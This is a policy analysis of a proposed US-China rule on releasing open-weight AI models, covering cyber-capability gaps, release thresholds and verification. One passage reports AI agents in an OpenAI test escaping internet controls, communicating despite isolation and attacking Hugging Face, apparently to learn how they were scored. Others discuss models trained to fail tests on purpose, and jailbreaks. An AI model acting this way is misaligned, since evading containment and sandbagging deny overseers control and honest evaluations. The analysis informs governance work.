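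The Chinese complaint is reasonable. Amodei would ask Beijing to accept a speed limit after Washington had deliberately held China back for several years, and the limit would preserve the American lead. He answers that without a lead, democracies couldn't risk slowing down at all. The treaty avoids this problem by holding both countries to the same limits, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead. That makes it fairer to China but less likely to win support in Washington.

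They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks an American president couldn't get such a treaty through the Senate. He predicts in an interview (Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*) that the two leaders will negotiate directly after an AI disaster kills many people. Washington would then have to verify that China had stopped, and he says the technology to do so with confidence doesn't exist today.

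## How much danger open-weight release adds, and to whom

Disagreements about a joint release rule usually start with how much harm publishing weights does. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm that publication adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools such as hacking software and textbooks. A very capable model can have a low marginal risk if criminals already have something just as good.

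How much danger a release adds depends on what the new model is compared with. Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 can still run it, so publishing GLM-5.3 added only the attacks that are possible with GLM-5.3 but not with GLM-5.2, and there may be few of these. But Chinese companies publish stronger models every few months, and a government that asked only whether each was much more dangerous than the last could approve many small increases that add up to a large one. It makes more sense to base a rule on which attacks hospitals, banks and power companies can currently withstand.

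The comparison should also include closed models as criminals encounter them, with filters on the answers and a company that can ban the user. Most tests don't measure them in this form. British and American government testers switched off the outer safeguards of American models to find the limits of what the models could do, so the scores exaggerate how much more useful a closed model would be to a criminal than an open one.

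### The gap in months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst who knew little about security, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

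AISI also tested the models on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Based on GLM-5.2's results, AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

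AISI cautions that its simulated network has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results don't cover biology or predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking skill that AISI saw in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

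CAISI, the American testing centre, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking skill and GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability. CAISI's comparison model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored somewhat lower on a set of hard hacking puzzles. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, places GLM-5.2 in the same range as Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

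The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Using this index, it estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* also reports an October result for hacking alone, in which GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

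| Measured by | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

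The real gap in general ability may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests and tests with secret questions, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking, a lag of four to seven months would mean an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3 did not yet match it, since it puts the model at the level the frontier had reached in January or February, although Axios had called GLM-5.3 nearly as good at hacking as American AI when Z.ai announced it.

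### What the months hide

A gap of a few months can still make a large difference to what an attacker can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's model in July, shortly before its weights were due for release. One part used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a known flaw to a working attack. Its 41 flaws are in the software that runs website code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent, against 76 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the worst outcome, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

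In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has given it access. Since GLM-5.2 typically stalled a third of the way through, this is roughly the ability that publishing Kimi K3 added.

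A one-in-ten success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and each attempt is cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At a real company, though, noisy failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeds.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because it had few advanced hacking answers to learn from. American officials accuse its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block such answers. If that explanation is right, filters on closed models also slow open-weight models' progress at hacking. The effect wouldn't last long, because a company can train the skill into its model directly, as Z.ai seems to have done almost by accident with GLM-5.3.

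The safeguards inside these models offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to turn a flaw into an attack without stating a criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this either. Because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, CAISI treats its results as the minimum misuse to expect.

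### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were right, so the result doesn't show how much GLM-5.2's advice would help.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. A person still has to carry out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that step in a randomised trial with 153 beginners. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks related to building a virus from genetic material, one with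 access to AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The trial comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, because the comparison group had the ordinary tools anyone has. By the lag estimates, open-weight models reached the level of mid-2025 closed models by about spring 2026, so publishing models of that level probably gave beginners little extra help. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of good advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows whether the result still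 holds.

### Bessent's evidence

Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. This is wrong as stated, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Anthropic's models to spy.

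Bessent had given a specific example eight days earlier at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said someone had turned off refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores and added, "That was a Chinese model." Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, relayed the remark from a Bloomberg report in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* and complained that he offered no public technical evidence. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the information France has published supports the complaint.

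The attack took place in October, when hackers turned up refrigerator temperatures overnight at about 700 shops and food businesses, spoiling the food and starting at least 15 fires. On 9 November French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) lists the clues: computers that the hackers had used, a link to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. None of them points to an AI model. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, which relies on a report in Ars Technica, says the hackers found the refrigerators with a Chinese-made scanning tool. Such a tool is an ordinary program that searches the internet for connected machines, not an AI model. Bessent may have had this tool in mind, or he may have seen secret intelligence.

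Even if the Iranians did use one, it probably made little difference. Experts thought the attack had been easy, and the maker of many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

There is better evidence that criminals are interested in Chinese models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Travis Lanham of Armadin, another security company, told Axios that the model lets attackers tailor their methods once they are inside a network. Both companies benefit when customers worry about attacks, and neither man describes a specific victim.

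So the tests show a growing ability to do harm, but few cases of harm done with open weights are publicly known. There may be more, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies and the victim of an attack rarely learns which model, if any, the attacker used.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented attack by AI agents in 2026, involved closed models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), citing OpenAI's disclosure, reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another,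 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Chinese commentators cite OpenAI's accident as a reason to doubt that Western models are safer. It does show that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless. But the accident gave criminals nothing they could use, and OpenAI could shut its agents down.

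The incident is better evidence that open weights help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because safeguards had stopped American models from helping. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* points out that American companies limit their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. The companies could add victims quickly, but a firm that already runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to wait. Any estimate of marginal risk should subtract such benefits. A rule that applied only to future, stronger models would leave GLM-5.2 available to defenders, though they might one day face attackers with a stronger model.

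### How much time a ban would buy

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, defenders already get that much warning even without limits on releases. AISI calls this preparation time. How much time a ban would add depends on who else releases model weights.

An American ban alone would add almost no warning time, and a joint ban would last only until a developer in another country published an equally good model or someone leaked or stole one. That might happen sooner than the end of a joint pause in development, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect to last a couple of years, because under a release ban the frontier would keep moving and outsiders could keep learning from hosted American and Chinese models. The effect of a temporary delay is easier to calculate, because the delay adds its own length to the warning time.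 A three-month delay would extend the warning from four to seven months to seven to ten. Z.ai's wait in August added two weeks.

Some defenders can fix a lot in those four months if they get the closed model at the start. In early 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and found 22 in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April alone, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

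But a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Closed models can do this too. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. Defenders therefore have to install repairs faster as well as find more flaws. In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn considers installation the hard part. The French refrigerators are a good example, because nobody will replace every obsolete controller within seven months, or even ten.

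A ban would help least with such old equipment, because people can already break into much of it without AI. It would probably help most with systems that are secure enough to stop ordinary hackers but take months to update, such as a hospital's patient-record system or a bank's older software. Three more months could be enough time to fix those systems before someone attacks them.

### Whether the harm falls equally

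Chinese and American users run much of the same software, so a model that finds flaws in Chrome or Windows endangers both. China's Ministry of State Security used the French attack in October to warn the Chinese public about weak passwords and machines needlessly exposed to the internet, as Global Times reported. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that Beijing might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

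Government-backed attacks are likely to hurt the United States more than China. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* quotes Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as warning that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes. He also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, alongside China, as America's competitors in AI. Hackers working for Russia, Iran and North Korea have many more reasons to attack America and its allies than to attack China. The war with Iran has already brought suspected hacks of the Los Angeles transit system and American water treatment plants (The Straits Times), although nothing public links them to an open-weight model. A free Chinese model would help such attackers and do China little harm.

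But American defenders are better equipped than Chinese ones. Many can use the strongest closed models, while no Chinese organisation was in the programme that gave early access to Mythos. Chinese hospitals and banks have to rely on Chinese models, but a ban on publishing weights would not leave them undefended, because Z.ai could supply its models through a hosted service or a private licence. Third countries would lose more from a ban. ORF Middle East argues that for most governments and companies, open models may be the only realistic basis for AI cyber defence in the near term.

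A biological attack would be the most evenly shared danger, since an epidemic that began in either country could reach the other within days. A rule limited to biology would also have little effect on Chinese developers' sales, because few customers choose a coding model for its knowledge of virology. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from the coding skill customers pay for, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is also likely to be good at exploiting them. A rule on hacking would therefore require Chinese companies to hold back some of their best products to reduce a danger that the United States has more reason to fear than China does.

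## Where a release rule would draw its line

A rule against releasing dangerous models needs a threshold, a measured value above which the rule applies. Negotiators could base it on the computation used to train a model, its number of parameters, its rank among the world's models, or the harm that tests indicate it could do. Only the tests measure danger directly, but they are slow and people can dispute the results, so officials have often preferred a number that developers can take from their own records.

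China has proposed a mixture of tests. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add the core technology of the strongest Chinese models to the export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the draft would cover a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats these tests as alternatives, so meeting one would be enough. The ministries wrote them for exports of Chinese technology, but a joint release rule could use the same kinds of test.

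### Training compute

The compute figure comes from the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models above 10²⁶ FLOP. His administration used the figure again in a January 2025 export rule on model weights, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. California's AI safety law, SB 53, still uses it. According to ChinaTalk, China's Commerce Ministry said it referred to international practice when drafting its own rule.

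Each rule uses the same number for a different purpose. The 2023 order covered reporting, and SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information. The export rule would have controlled the weights of certain closed models only, according to a translation by the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). China's draft matters most to companies that give their weights away. Washington and Beijing have chosen the same figure without agreeing on what it should restrict.

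In a leaked draft of the export rule, American officials justified the 10²⁶-operation threshold by writing that technical experts across the government expected models trained with that much compute to make national security threats much easier to carry out. They were particularly worried about military uses and about non-experts building weapons of mass destruction, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*. This was a forecast about the next generation of models, and Chinese developers have since built models with strong hacking skills using less compute.

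Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. They could therefore prepare for a compute rule months before release, whereas a test needs a model to work on. Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute from the six-operation rule of thumb, which can be written as a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The formula is approximate, and it works best for the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a fixed body of text.

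### Mixture-of-experts models

The word "active" matters in the formula because many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and the rest stay idle, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters. *A Survey on System and Architecture Optimization Techniques* explains that developers can make a mixture-of-experts model larger while limiting the computation it needs for each use. This suits Chinese companies because they are short of computing power.

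Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a fifth of the 10²⁶ compute threshold, so the draft would cover the model only because of its size (or its rank). Reaching the threshold would take about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters had been active, training on 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold.

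Training a dense model with 1.9 trillion parameters on only 9 trillion tokens takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model crosses the compute threshold but stays below the size threshold.

| Model | Estimated compute | At least 10²⁶ FLOP? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts, 2.4 trillion parameters (95 billion active), 36 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
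| The same model, 175 trillion tokens | 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Dense, 1.9 trillion parameters, 9 trillion tokens | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| dots.llm1, 142 billion parameters (14 billion active), 11.2 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10²³ | No | No |

The last model in the table shows how much a government could underrate this design by relying on a compute threshold. In the *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025), the developer, rednote-hilab, says the model performs about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size on the same amount of text would take five times as much compute as training dots.llm1.

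### How the numbers age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and his co-authors cite, a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October. Kimi K3 was therefore below a 10²⁶ threshold when British and American testers found that it could attack small company networks on its own.

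The size threshold, which covers only a handful of exceptional models today, could also soon cover every company's main product. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model in the world in July 2026, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) on 人民网, the People's Daily website. Only three other Chinese models have crossed 2 trillion, but ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi to do so. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

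Raising the threshold would spare those ordinary models, but it would also exempt smaller models that had become dangerous. Neither threshold in the Chinese draft would cover GLM-5.3, which has only 753 billion parameters, yet Z.ai thought the model's hacking skill was a good enough reason to delay publishing the weights.

Developers can also design around a size threshold. To publish without a licence, a company could build a 1.9-trillion-parameter model and train it for longer. It could also train a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and remove some of the experts before publication, perhaps without losing much ability. A compute threshold is harder to avoid for a company that has already found every easy way to save compute, but a mixture-of-experts design or distillation could greatly reduce the compute it needed.

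The choice of threshold also affects which country a joint rule would restrict. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would currently cover no released Chinese models, so any model it did cover would almost certainly be American. A size threshold would be easy to apply to Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters in a published file. But American companies generally keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so outsiders couldn't tell which ones it covered. Each government could therefore propose a technically reasonable threshold that placed most of the burden on the other.

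### The world's top ten

The ranking test would cover models that the two numbers leave out, possibly including GLM-5.3. Under the draft, a model is at a "global leading level" if public evaluations place it in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The evaluations can come from mainstream testing organisations in any country or from large industrial platforms. The draft doesn't name any of them, and they often disagree, according to ChinaTalk.

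With so many measures, the test could cover almost any successful model. A cheap model could enter the top ten for usage because companies chose it for simple customer service. Stranger still, a developer that improved its safeguards could push its model into the top ten for safety and so need a licence to publish it. Even if the two countries agreed on a list of measures, they could still dispute how to apply them. Li, Jiang and Liu, in *AI Development and Innovation*, compare American and Chinese models on language, academic knowledge and safety, in English and Chinese. A model could easily make the top ten in Chinese but not in English.

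A ranking changes whenever somebody else releases a model. On Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a regularly updated comparison of large open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had the highest scores, followed by GLM-5.3 and Ling 3.1 Flash 1019. The numbers 1017 and 1019 look like mid-October dates, so new versions were probably reaching the top of the list within days of the draft. A company could also fill several places with versions of one model unless the rule counted them together.

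The test doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does, because the top ten always has ten places. But if American companies released ten stronger models next month, a Chinese model could drop out of the ranking, and its developer could then publish it even though it was just as dangerous as before. If American companies slowed down instead, more Chinese models would enter the top ten and Beijing would have to restrict them, so a joint rule based on rank would become stricter for one country when the other showed restraint.

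This kind of test makes more sense for protecting valuable technology, which is one of Beijing's purposes. In the official answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry promises to remove technologies from China's export-control catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That would not protect a hospital with old software, because an outdated model may still be good enough to break into its network.

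Timing is also a problem, because public evaluators usually rank models that people can already use. If a company published the weights on the first day, the ranking would come too late to prevent their release. A rule could require a few weeks of hosted access first, as Z.ai provided for GLM-5.3, so that evaluators could test the model before anyone downloaded it.

### Testing for dangerous skills

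A capability test avoids most of these problems because it measures what a model can do, regardless of its size or how its developer built it. A rule based on such a test would cover a small model that was good at hacking but not a huge one that was good only at translation.

China's draft has some tests of this kind in its entries on AI agents. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that these refer to how long a chain of tasks an agent can carry out, how accurate and successful it is, and how well it operates computer systems. The ministries also propose banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and requiring licences for AI that helps find software flaws. But some of the bans concern technology aimed at sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure. GLM-5.3 became good at hacking during general training, so a rule based on intended use might not cover it.

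The draft would also require a licence for models trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model would be exempt if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several safety conditions. The requirement might help keep Chinese secrets from foreigners, but a model's training data are a poor guide to its hacking skill. According to Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill even without cybersecurity data in its training.

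For a joint rule, the two governments would have to agree on the tasks and a pass mark. Existing standards for general ability won't do. *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), a Chinese national standard for testing large models, groups its metrics under understanding and generation. High scores on both would not show whether a model could hack into a bank.

Even a well-designed test can give inconsistent results. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated company network. If that is its true success rate, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of failing all of another ten attempts, so two honest laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. With 50 attempts, the chance of no success falls to about half a per cent. Even at the $85 a run that AISI estimated for Anthropic's models, 50 attempts would cost $4,250, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

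The two laboratories would also have to give the model the same tools and amount of time, and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. For open-weight models they should turn the safeguards off, because a criminal can remove them. For a hosted model it would be reasonable to take the company's filters into account if they worked well. The same model might then be safe enough to sell as a service but too dangerous to publish. Chinese companies would complain that this favoured American ones, but the different treatment would reflect how much control a developer keeps over each kind of model.

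A developer that knew the exact test tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping its hacking skill. But a developer that knew nothing about the test couldn't predict whether its model could be released, and it might suspect the other government of moving the threshold. The best compromise is probably to publish the types of task and the threshold, keep the tasks secret, and replace them regularly.

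Capability thresholds also go out of date, but more slowly than the others. If a test used known flaws in Chrome, a high score would matter less once nearly everyone had installed the fixes. A test of how much a model helped beginners in a biology laboratory could stay useful for longer, because weaknesses in the human body are harder to fix than flaws in software.

Testing every model would be wasteful, so the two governments could use size or compute to decide which models need a test, then use the results to decide which ones a company may publish. The threshold for testing can be much lower than the thresholds in China's draft, because a model that crossed it would only have to be tested. A threshold of 500 billion parameters, for example, would have covered GLM-5.3 without burdening the developers of models as small as dots.llm1. The threshold would have to fall as smaller models became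 more capable.

### Later versions and copies

A short round of fine-tuning can remove safeguards or improve a dangerous skill while barely changing a model's total training compute. Training the 2.4-trillion-parameter model from the example on another billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.003 per cent of its original training compute, and would leave its size the same. SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, but this matters only for a long second round of training.

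The rule could require a new test after any major change to a hosted model, but people in countries outside the agreement may be the ones changing an open-weight model. Testers would therefore have to imitate them before the weights are published, by fine-tuning a copy for hacking and measuring how good it became. That would give a better idea of the danger than testing only the original model, though criminals might later find methods the testers hadn't tried.

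A distilled copy can be below both numerical thresholds even if the original model was far above them. China's Commerce Ministry says its controls wouldn't apply to lightweight versions that run on users' own devices, such as phones and personal computers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry hasn't fully defined these versions, and warn companies not to assume that calling something an "on-device model" will exempt it. The exemption makes sense for a phone assistant that can only summarise messages, but it would be a mistake for a small model that had learned most of a larger one's hacking skill.

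The two governments could count the original model's training compute as part of the copy's. That would be simple when a company distilled its own model. But if a Chinese company had distilled Claude, American negotiators would want to include Anthropic's compute, and the Chinese company would have to admit the distillation. China's Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM, has said that the United States uses "various fabricated grounds" to punish Chinese companies, so the ministry is unlikely to accept such a calculation. A capability test would avoid this dispute, because a dangerous copy would fail the test wherever its skills came from.

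The Chinese ministries propose to exclude technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. This is realistic, but ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies a reason to rush out their next models before the rule becomes final. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a temporary registration procedure, then published weights and licensed technology abroad, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. They may have planned these releases long before the announcement.

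Long negotiations over a joint rule would create the same incentive in both countries. The two governments could reduce it by asking developers to hold back models above a provisional threshold while the talks continued. They would also have to say when a changed version of a published model counts as new. If they exempted every model derived from Kimi K3, Moonshot could keep improving it and publish each version without testing it. Moonshot should therefore have to test any new version before publishing its weights, even though the original remains free to download.

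## How each side could check the other's compliance

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a threshold, each would want evidence that the other was respecting it. Some promises would be harder to check than others. Outsiders can see when a company publishes weights, but testing happens inside the company before release, and training can go on for months in a data centre without producing anything an outsider would see.

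| Promise | What anyone can see | What requires access | What a violator might hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not to publish weights above a threshold | The published file and what it can do | Records of who copied the weights | Who published them, and why |
| To test before release | The release and any published results | Whether the company tested the model it released | A model that underperformed on purpose |
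| Not to train above a threshold | Large data centres | What the chips are computing | Undeclared chips and undeclared work |

### A file anyone can download

American officials could check whether a Chinese company had published a forbidden model by downloading the file, counting its parameters and running the agreed test. They wouldn't need inspectors or Beijing's permission. Chinese officials could check American companies in the same way. This works as long as the threshold is based on size or capability, because the file doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model.

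The check comes too late to keep the file from criminals, who can download it as soon as officials can. If a forbidden model were as popular as GLM-5.3, a site that removed it after one day would already have served more than 13,000 downloads.

Monitoring can therefore protect the public only by deterring developers, who would know that everyone could see what they had done. Deterrence should work on companies that publish under their own names and have customers to lose, but it works less well when nobody knows who published a model. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral AI offered only as a hosted service, and within days Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The source was easy to identify because Mistral had little to lose by explaining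 the leak.

### A model with no owner

A company accused of breaking an international agreement would have much more to lose. Suppose the two governments have banned the publication of any model that scores above a certain level on a joint hacking test. A new account posts a large model called Heron without naming a developer. Within two days, security researchers in several countries say it is better at hacking than any other open-weight model they have seen. The download site removes it, but people keep sharing copies. An American and a Chinese laboratory each run the joint test and find that Heron scores well above the limit.

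Investigators then have to find out who trained Heron. They would probably start by comparing its weights with those of published models, because fine-tuning usually changes the numbers only slightly. If nothing matched, they could compare Heron's answers with those of hosted models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses such behavioural fingerprinting as a way to identify a model from outside. A resemblance would be a clue but not proof, since a model distilled from another may also answer like it.

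Suppose Heron resembles a hosted model from a company in Shanghai. The company compares the file with its own weights, admits that they match, and says the weights were stolen. An employee may have leaked them, or foreign hackers may have taken them. But the company may also have published Heron itself, to win users without openly breaking the rule, and officials may have encouraged it. The file would be identical in every case. Most of the evidence that could distinguish these cases, such as records of who copied the weights, is inside the company, where the Chinese authorities control access to it.

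American intelligence agencies might know more, but sharing their evidence could reveal how they got it. Beijing would have a fair reason to keep American investigators out, because the records that might clear the Chinese company would also show how it protects its other models. Washington would probably react the same way if the weights came from an American company.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring governments to report breaches. They argue that a government should usually notice a breach on its own territory before foreigners do, so its silence would count against it. If Beijing had used the incident channel to report the theft before Heron appeared, the company's story would be easier to believe. But a company can fail to notice a theft, and a government can report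 one that never happened.

For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly tough steps. Washington would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those that have served arms treaties. It could then ask for a focused investigation, in this case of the company's access records. If doubts remained, it could seek more intrusive checks, demand that the company switch off some of its computers during the inquiry, or impose a partial penalty. Switching off computers would do nothing about Heron, but a reasonable partial penalty might be to let American companies publish models no more dangerous than Heron, since withholding them would no longer protect many people.

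The two governments could avoid much of the argument about motives by making each country responsible for any weights that escape from its territory, whatever the reason. A 1972 convention similarly makes a country that launches a satellite liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. This rule would give both governments a strong reason to improve their companies' security. But it would also let one government put the other in breach by having spies steal a model and publish it. A fairer version would reduce the penalty for a government that reported the theft promptly and opened the relevant records.

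### Tying a test to the model released

If a developer promises to test a model, outsiders can see the release and perhaps a score in the announcement, but they can't see whether the test took place or whether the company changed the model afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it.

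A hash can be used to check whether a released open-weight model is the one that was tested. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The testers would publish the hash of the file they had tested. On release day, anyone could download the weights, calculate their hash and compare it with the published one. The developer would also have to submit any compressed versions, because each has its own hash.

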